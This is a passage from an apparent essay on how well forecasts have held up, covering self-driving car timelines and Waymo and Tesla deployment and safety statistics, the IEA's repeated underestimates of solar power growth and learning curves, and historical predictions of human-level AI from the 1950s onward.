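| 2021: 2021 | 2026: 2027 | 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 |
| 2015: 2017 (whole series) | 2026: 2027 | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.9 |

Over eleven years of forecasts, the predicted wait shrank from two years to one. At that pace, the last year would take another eleven, but Tesla has made real progress in 2026 and the pace may not hold. Someone whose 99% confidence is justified should miss about one such date in a hundred, but Musk has missed all of his earlier ones.

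Urmson's forecasts appear to have slipped much further. By 2019 he was running Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and said driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". That put his forecast about 39 years past his earlier date of 2020, a shift that took four years. But a reader of Brooks's post pointed out that in the fuller quotation, Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a slow phase-in after that. Brooks replied that the reader was looking for a meaning the words didn't have, because Urmson clearly thought level 5 was decades away.

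The reader had a point, since small deployments did come within five years. But Urmson had also talked of tens of thousands of vehicles in the same period, and Waymo, the American leader, had only about 1,500 in May 2025. Urmson's dates of 2020 and 2049 to 2069 refer to different stages of adoption, so a slip rate calculated from them means little.

### Why a good demonstration proved so little

At a 1987 robotics conference that Brooks attended, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn near Munich. Driverless taxis opened to the public 33 years later. When a Tesla owner offered to show Brooks how well the car handled a motorway into Boston, Brooks answered that average performance leaves out the edge cases, which were delaying deployment.

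A self-driving car can do well in a demonstration and still not be ready for widespread use. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It would complete a ten-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. At one mistake per 1,000 miles, they would have made about 33,300 dangerous mistakes, or about 360 a day.

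Rare events are hard to prepare for because there are so many kinds. In November 2025 a lorry was unloading outside Brooks's house, on a steep street in San Francisco, and a pallet stuck out past its side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to drive past. Brooks stood in front of it until it backed up, and it tried twice more. He thinks a human driver would have seen the problem at once and turned round. Nobody planning a demonstration would have thought to include that pallet, but a fleet that drives in a city all day will regularly meet something like it.

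### How many miles it takes to match a human driver

Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about one per 100 million miles driven. That is a terrible number of deaths in a country that drives trillions of miles a year, but it is a very low rate for a tester to measure. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as dangerous as human drivers. The chance that it covers some distance without a single death is:

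chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, a tester needs a distance at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when the death rate times the miles equals about 3, so:

miles needed = 3 ÷ (1 death per 100 million miles) = 300 million

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with a slightly higher death rate and got 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need nearly 14 years to drive 300 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 470 million miles, and two would raise it to 630 million. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far longer if the improvement is modest. A fleet that is 20% safer would need about 7 billion miles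 to have an even chance of proving it.

No company could have done this by 2021. The executives who promised level 4 fleets by then were assuming, knowingly or not, that regulators and passengers would accept weaker evidence.

Crashes that injure people are much more common than crashes that kill, so it takes less driving to compare a fleet's injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo publishes crash rates for human drivers in the cities where it operates, on the types of road it uses. Those rates can be used to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

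| Event | Human drivers, per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US average) | About 0.01 | 300 million |

A company whose cars drive a few million miles can learn whether they injure people more often than human drivers do. It still has to assume that a fleet with few injuries will also have few deaths. That seems likely, because most fatal crashes begin the same way as crashes that injure people. But a software fault that made many cars fail in the same way at once might not show up in millions of miles of driving.

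### Maps, helpers, permits and money

Waymo reduced the number of surprises by limiting where its cars go. Quartz (2026) noted that they drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This is a sensible way to reach level 4, but success in one city doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The approach also slowed expansion to other roads. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and only began returning to them in late July.

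The cars also get help from people. When a car can't work out what to do, it sends images to a remote employee, who can tell it, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light. SAE's definitions allow this at level 4, since the software still does the driving. Brooks thinks it falls short of what level 4 promised, and wrote in January that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. Figures from California's regulator suggest they need it far less often. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance between July and September, about one every 200 miles or four per 100 rides. That count may leave out advice that cars received while moving.

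Human helpers cost little per car when cars need help at different times, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many of Waymo's cars needing help at once. The cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it would change the software so that the cars act more decisively in a power cut.

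Waiting for permits has delayed self-driving cars, though probably less than companies have implied. Musk's 2015 forecast allowed one year for regulatory approval. In August 2026, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties after years of reports on its crashes and rides. But Arizona had few rules from the start, and Waymo still did not open there until 2020.

Self-driving taxis are also costly to run. They need no driver, but someone still has to clean and charge them, shut doors that passengers leave open, and pay for the sensors. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other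 businesses, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

Most of the early competitors were unable or unwilling to keep funding their self-driving programs. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber handed its self-driving unit to Urmson's Aurora in December 2020. Lyft sold its own unit in April 2021, though Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides by that September. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

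Cruise, owned by General Motors, got further, running the first regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about it. GM suspended the service. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated". They were right about Cruise, whose service GM shut down in December 2024, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

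### Where the services stand in late 2026

Hong reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next. Counts vary by source. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave the total as 14 cities, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gave it as 13 metropolitan areas.

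In February, Waymo gave more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas. In September, it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, a record. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than the previous peak in April, so growth in its oldest markets has slowed, while the number of cities it serves has more than doubled.

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that in October Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million. A record of that length without any deaths would show parity with the average American driver, but Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person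 in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but crash rates normally count every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault. The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes rural roads and freeways.

For less severe crashes, the evidence is now strong. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate). Waymo produced these figures itself and made some choices in its favour, such as raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

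*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a similar advantage by comparing federal crash reports for driverless cars with police records for human drivers. The researchers, who work for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), warned that the two sources follow different reporting rules. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles in four cities, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's president, quoted in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), said the cars were safer "on a limited scale". Austin was the exception, according to Lewinsky in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo had driven few miles there by 2024, and its own later figures for Austin are about as good as those for its other cities.

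Tesla is years behind Waymo. It opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor. That October, Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 cars by December. In November he said it would double, which meant about 60 cars. He also wanted the service to be in six more cities by the end of the year, but it reached none of them. The monitors seemed to have left the Austin cars by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced its millionth mile without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

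A million miles is just about enough to compare Tesla's injury crashes with those of human drivers, but comparing serious ones takes 14 times that distance. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's latest total, 10 million "autonomous" miles, may include miles with a monitor aboard. The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, is carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December.

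Baidu's driverless taxi service in China is comparable in size to Waymo's. Baidu told investors that its Apollo Go taxis gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in a single week in October 2025, and Waymo averaged about 290,000 a week that year. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller fleets in Chinese cities, and WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi. Perhaps half of the driverless taxi service that now exists is outside the United States, so judging the old forecasts only by American cities would leave it out.

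### Which forecasts came true

Two of the forecasts came true about three years late. Brin's forecast that ordinary people would ride in driverless cars came true in 2020, if the 2017 rides don't count because an employee sat in the driver's seat. General Motors' forecast of a commercial robotaxi service in a dense city came true in 2022, when Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, but the service stopped the following year.

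Other predictions came true in a narrower form. Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox have built the kind of taxi Ford predicted, one without a steering wheel, but in small numbers and about five years after Ford's date. Musk predicted that in 2019 people would be able to fall asleep while the cars they already owned drove them. Passengers can now do this, but only in driverless taxis within their service areas.

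The forecasts of wide adoption are still far from being met. Zimmer's is the clearest, because he named a share of rides. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, and Lyft gave 828 million the year before, so even if every Waymo ride had been a Lyft ride, the share would have been under 2%. Teenagers still need licences, Nissan does not sell a car that drives itself without supervision, and there are not yet a million Teslas that need no attention from a driver.

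Waymo's dates for opening in new cities have been much more accurate. It promised Austin and Atlanta for 2025 and opened in both. It then promised five more cities for 2026 and had added about ten by the end of October. In February it also talked of opening in more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo, a target it will probably miss. These forecasts were easier to make than Ford's or Zimmer's because they looked only a year ahead and Waymo was repeating something it had already done.

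### Brooks's predictions and where he was too slow

Brooks wrote most of his 2018 predictions in the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table lists the main ones about driverless taxis, along with the situation in December 2026.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Phoenix suburbs, October 2020; San Francisco, 2022 |
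| Such a service in 10 major US cities | 2025 | 2026 |
| Such a service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities so far |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in a restricted area | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with some limits |
| Every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |
| A city reserves a sizeable area for driverless cars | 2027 (and by 2031) | No city is close |

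A prediction of "no earlier than 2032", like Gartner's band of "more than 10 years", can be wrong only if the event comes early. Writing "no earlier than 2100" in every row would be even less likely to produce an error. Brooks's dates still deserve credit because he chose them when carmakers were promising fleets by 2019 and 2021, and his date for ten cities was one year off.

His worst miss is the prediction for 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo already had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put it in a category he had added called "hemming and hawing" rather than marking it as a plain error, because the cars have remote helpers and often stop in awkward places. The category covers cases where the result resembles the prediction but the method isn't what people had promised.

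He has some reason to insist on this, because the original promise was a car that needed no human help. But his 2018 wording described what passengers could do, and they have been able to do it, with small restrictions, since 2024. On a plain reading, his forecast was at least eight years too late. General Motors' date for the same sort of service was five years too early and Ford's was three years too early, so the companies were closer on timing, though he was much closer on the number of cities.

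In the summer, Brooks relaxed his standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and agreed to count taxis with remote helpers towards the 50 cities. He then declared, eighteen months early, that he had been right to predict driverless taxis would not reach that many cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not possibly grow fivefold the next year. But by the end of October it had tripled to 15. It now needs to grow a little more than threefold in 2027 to reach 50, and its published list would take it only to 30, so he will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

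He also underestimated Tesla. In January he wrote that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that a taxi without a steering wheel was years away, if it ever came. Tesla put one on the road within the year. He has also been too optimistic. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

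## Solar power, where the forecasts erred on the slow side

Brooks's worst miss was a date at least eight years too late. Forecasters of solar photovoltaic (PV) power also predicted progress that was too slow, almost every year for two decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, projects the growth of solar panels in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Through the 2000s and 2010s, it kept expecting the world to add panels at roughly the current pace, but the pace kept rising.

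### Projected and actual additions

Solar capacity is the output of panels in full sun, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the capacity of a large nuclear reactor, though a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity over a year because of night and cloud. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010* projected that solar capacity would grow from 23 GW in 2009 to 410 GW in 2035, or about 15 GW a year.

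The table sets that projection beside four later ones. The 2012 figure is from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012). Terje Osmundsen, a solar company executive, calculated the 2013 figure in the trade magazine PES (2014). ScienceAlert and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the last two. The actual figures are rounded.

| Projection made in | Projected additions (GW a year) | Actual additions that year | Actual additions five years later |
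|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15, on average to 2035 | About 15 | About 50 |
| 2012 | 22, on average to 2035 | About 30 | About 100 |
| 2013 | 26, on average to 2035 | Nearly 40 | About 100 |
| Early 2016 | 50, then levelling out | About 75 | About 170 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 by 2035 | About 100 | Over 400 |

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew a well-known chart comparing these projections with actual additions. The actual additions climb steeply, while each year's projection branches off as a nearly flat line. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey observed that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but hardly ever changed the trend that followed.

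The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025, the latest full year available, according to the IEA count reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is 40 times the average the agency projected in 2010. Other counts are higher. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* (2026) reports 664 GW from the trade association SolarPower Europe, and *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from the IEA's photovoltaic research programme (IEA PVPS), gives about 690 GW. Part of the gap probably comes from whether the counters use the panels' rated output or the smaller amount a plant can feed into the grid. The highest count is 14% above the lowest, a much smaller difference than the error in the projections.

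These projections also give a slip rate if the arrival threshold is 410 GW. The 2010 outlook projected that level for 2035. If growth in the 2012 outlook is spread evenly, the date becomes about 2027. The projected date therefore moved eight years earlier in two years, a slip rate of −4. The world passed 410 GW in 2018, 8 years after the 2010 outlook rather than 25.

### Projected and actual costs

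The agency's cost forecasts were too high. Its 2010 outlook forecast that electricity from large solar plants would cost an average of $280 per megawatt-hour between 2010 and 2020 and $157 between 2021 and 2035, with the cheapest plants in the later period at $99. The International Renewable Energy Agency, a separate body, put the actual world average for 2024 at about $43, in dollars worth less than the 2009 dollars used in the outlook.

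The 2013 outlook forecast a 2020 cost of $130 to $190, depending on the region. IRENA's figure for 2020 was about $57. Osmundsen argued that the forecast was out of date when it was published, because American developers were already signing contracts at under $100, even with the value of their tax credit added back. The average price in South Africa's auctions fell from nearly $300 in 2011 to about $100 in 2013. Osmundsen's company sold solar power, so he had an interest in the argument, but signed contracts are better evidence of prices than models are. According to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast inadequately low, includes serious errors, says NGO* (2015), the Energy Watch Group, a German-led campaign group, complained that the industry had already reached the investment costs the agency assumed for 2025 to 2040.

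The cost of building a large solar plant fell 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to IRENA figures reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

### The learning curve

Costs fall as an industry makes more of something, because manufacturers waste less material, build bigger factories and improve the design. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, noticed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant share each time total production doubled. That share is the *learning rate*, and the relationship is called Wright's law or the learning curve:

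later cost = earlier cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

number of doublings = log₂(later cumulative capacity ÷ earlier cumulative capacity)

At the end of 2011 the world had 67 GW of solar panels. Suppose a plant then cost $3.00 per watt and the learning rate was 20%. When capacity doubled to 134 GW, the cost would be 3.00 × 0.8 = $2.40. At 268 GW it would be $1.92.

At a constant 22 GW a year, as in the 2012 outlook, the first doubling of cumulative capacity takes three years, the second six and the third twelve, so the cost falls more and more slowly. If annual additions grow quickly instead, doublings keep coming every two or three years, and the lower cost attracts more buyers.

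The IEA's 2010 model did use a learning curve, with a learning rate of 17% for solar panels, the highest of any technology on its list. But the model projected few doublings of capacity to apply it to. The next table separates the two errors. It uses the figure of about 2,800 GW for 2025 from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), starts from 37 GW at the end of 2010, and assumes that the outlook's additions were the same each year.

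| | Capacity at the end of 2025 | Doublings since 2010 | Learning rate | Building cost as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 outlook | About 260 GW | 2.8 | 17% | 59% |
| Actual capacity with the outlook's learning rate | 2,800 GW | 6.2 | 17% | 31% |
| What happened | 2,800 GW | 6.2 | About 29% | 12% |

Correcting the capacity alone would have cut the predicted cost by about half. The rest of the error came from faster learning than the agency assumed.

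The forecast capacity was too low because the agency tied it to government policy. Its central scenario at the time, the New Policies Scenario, counted only the measures governments had announced. Koomey thought this treated policy as the main driver of solar power, perhaps the only one. He also thought the forecast contradicted itself, because it kept sales at about 100 GW a year for two decades while panels became much cheaper. Starting from 500 GW, twenty years of such sales would double capacity 2.3 times. If costs fell by 20% to 25% with each doubling, the range he gives, the total fall would be 40% to 49%. He also suspected that the model had built-in limits on how much wind and solar power a grid could take. In a study of an American government model around 2000, he and his colleagues had found three layers of such limits on wind.

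The agency had some reason for caution. Solar generating costs fell 44% between early 2010 and early 2012, but factories could then make about 20 GW more cells a year than they were producing, and some manufacturers were selling at a loss. Q-Cells, the largest cell maker in Europe, went bankrupt in April 2012. The 2012 outlook projected that costs would fall more slowly once the glut ended, but they kept falling quickly.

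### The agency's reply

The IEA says its critics misread the outlook. In the FAQ for the *World Energy Outlook 2020*, it writes that the outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast" and that people sometimes misrepresent its central scenario as one. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) notes that the 2024 edition says much the same. On this account, the projections were conditional forecasts, like the fusion dates that depended on funding, except that governments did more than the IEA had assumed.

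This is partly right. The foreword to the 2010 outlook calls predicting governments "a hazardous business" and says that the agency took them at their word. Support for solar power later increased, especially in China, and a projection that leaves out future policies will be too low if governments keep adding them.

But the agency also published scenarios with much stronger policies, and solar power outgrew those too. In the 2012 outlook's climate scenario, where governments do what is needed to limit global warming to 2 °C, solar panels produce 1,371 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035. They produced about 2,800 in 2025, twice as much and ten years sooner, although governments had done far less than the scenario required. Fatih Birol, the economist who now heads the agency, has said that the climate scenario's solar numbers were "on the dot" (quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group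 releases PV graphics*), which may be true of some other edition but not of the 2012 one.

Gabriel Lopez and two colleagues at LUT University in Finland later checked every outlook from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar power were far too low. In the most ambitious scenario they examined, which reaches net-zero emissions by 2050, solar additions peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world added more than that in 2025 by two of the three counts above.

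The reply also doesn't cover the agency's separate reports on renewable energy, which do contain forecasts. In 2020 the agency forecast 1,092 GW of new renewable capacity of all kinds for 2022 to 2026. Two years later its forecast for the same period was 76% higher, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (2022). Some of that increase came from new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

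People base decisions on the agency's numbers, whatever it calls them. The agency has described its outlook as the world's "most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", as pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) points out. In the 2013 edition, it calculated that solar power would need $1.6 trillion in subsidies by 2035, based on its cost assumptions. AEI's *Hits and Misses* (2025) sensibly points out that a scenario has to be plausible to be useful, even if it isn't a prediction.

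Even Greenpeace, which supports solar power, consistently underestimated it, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. In 2013 Bloomberg's energy analysts expected 1,450 GW of new panels by 2030, a yearly pace about two and a half times what the IEA forecast. The world had installed that much by about the end of 2023.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

If the trend was so regular, extending it might have worked better than asking experts or building an elaborate model. Two studies tested this.

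In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of cost forecast for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The first were ranges that experts had given in structured interviews and surveys. The second were extrapolations from the data available in various past years, using either Wright's law or a version of Moore's law in which cost falls by a constant share each year whatever the output. The extrapolations were closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts, and their ranges were more likely to contain those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

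The experts were less accurate than the models and also more confident, giving narrower ranges for 2030. Social pressure may explain some of their caution. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the researcher Ajay Gambhir said that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that much.

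Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, tested the extrapolation method on more than 50 technologies by forecasting from past data and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They also collected 2,905 projections from the large models that climate researchers use. The average projected fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. Using their own method, they calculated that switching rapidly to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage.

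These results support extrapolating costs, but they don't show how many panels people will buy. Way and colleagues' cost forecasts depend on assumptions about deployment, so someone still has to forecast how fast capacity will grow, and a large part of the IEA's error came from that forecast. The sample probably favours extrapolation too, since technologies with long cost records are mostly ones that kept selling. When output grows steadily, Wright's law and Moore's law fit the past equally well, so the data can't easily show whether rising production caused costs to fall or only coincided with the fall. That distinction matters when forecasting costs for an industry whose growth is expected to slow.

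Extrapolating a trend also doesn't show when it will end, which is a problem for forecasts of AI progress too. The IEA's 2025 scenarios have additions averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*), and its newest forecast comes to about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). Both again show annual additions staying flat, but this time the market may be flat too. SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall 8% in 2026, mostly because of a policy change in China. *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) also forecasts a fall, with a recovery from 2027. Lopez and his colleagues, however, expect 1,000 GW a year before 2030.

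### Why solar forecasts are easy to check

Anyone can check those predictions in 2030, which is unusual in a trend report. The IEA predicted an amount of solar power, in units that other organisations also count, instead of a date for its "arrival". Readers can pick any threshold, such as 410 GW, and work out the date each edition implies. The Horizon Report's panels never said how many classrooms would be using games, so readers can't do the same with their forecasts.

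Solar panels were also on sale long before 2010 and did the same job in 2025, so the forecasts covered only price and adoption, and no one could redefine the product as the Horizon Report did with mobile learning. Factories make panels by the million, so the cost record has many small steps, unlike the record for fusion machines.

Errors also showed up within a year, since each outlook came out alongside new figures for actual additions. The agency was still slow to correct them. The 2018 outlook, which appeared after Hoekstra had published his chart, projected that additions would fall until 2035.

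## Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely means a machine that can do whatever a human mind can do, but forecasters define it differently. They also have no yearly count to check their forecasts against, as solar forecasters had with new panels. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and since 2016 one group has repeatedly asked researchers nearly the same question, which makes it possible to measure a slip rate. For about half a century the predicted date moved back, as it did for fusion. Since 2020 it has moved earlier, much faster than it ever moved back.

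### The founders' dates

Around 1960, forecasters usually expected human-level AI in about twenty years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a US Air Force study group did not expect machines to do much military thinking on their own before 1980.

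Simon's sentence is the most famous of these, but lists of failed predictions usually quote it without the surrounding paragraph. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve face-to-face contact. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and spend more time maintaining the systems that did it. That was a decent forecast of adoption by 1980, but the forecast of capability failed because no machine in 1980 could do most human work at any price. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, dates the sentence to 1965, but the forecast also fails with the resulting deadline of 1985.

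In a 1957 talk, Simon also made a narrower forecast, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 40 years after the talk. The threshold was clear enough for everyone to agree on when it had been met.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He was 33 when he made the first forecast and died in 2016 without seeing it come true. If a generation is 30 years, the second forecast was for 1997 and also failed.

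Minsky's best-known forecast is one he denied making. In a *Life* magazine article on a Stanford robot, the journalist Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". The quotation would mean that Minsky had moved his date about twenty years earlier between 1967 and 1970, which is possible but is another reason for doubt. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists it among his failed predictions.

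Good is the only one of the founders who left a series of dates.

| Year | What Good forecast | Central date | Forecast distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, setting off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | 1994, plus or minus 10 | 24 |

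Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved 16 years later, or two years for each year that passed. This slip rate of 2 is the same as in Turchi's rule for fusion. The thresholds in his forecasts differ a little, but in both 1959 and 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion to follow soon after the first good machine, so he was probably thinking of roughly the same event in all of them.

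In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. The first group's forecast had failed by 1992. The second group's period ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and whether they were wrong depends on how much of adult intelligence one thinks a chatbot had. Unlike the famous predictions, the largest group's answer still looks reasonable.

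Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow jobs. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, reportedly hoping for a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 he told a reporter that it would take five to 500 years, a range that, like Gartner's "more than 10 years", was almost impossible to get wrong. He thought it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

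### The study of 95 predictions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, paid two researchers to collect published predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 that gave a date for AI. These most often placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted each other considerably and were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed.

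Many people have repeated the second finding, but it came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The two researchers had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One of its eight possible values was "expert authority", which appeared 62 times, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Experts who gave reasons for a date were therefore counted as non-experts, and non-experts who relied on experts could be counted as experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Good were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that Grace was right.

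Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person making them.

| Group | Share predicting 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts differ, although the data are very sparse. People who work on general AI are the most optimistic, which is unsurprising, since those who thought it was a century away would probably have chosen another subject. The corrected table does not show that any group is better at forecasting.

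The clustering at 15 to 25 years is weak evidence that the predicted distance to human-level AI has stayed constant, as it has for fusion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the collection came from three sources, so they don't form a single series: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection by the research project AI Impacts, also has six predictions from before 1980 that probably put human-level AI fewer years away than later ones did, so the distance seems to have grown at first. AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, so a list of famous predictions will make a field look more optimistic than it was.

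### The Maes–Garreau law

The same data can be used to test the Maes–Garreau law, a popular explanation for these dates. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die, in time for them to enjoy it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly named the law after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau.

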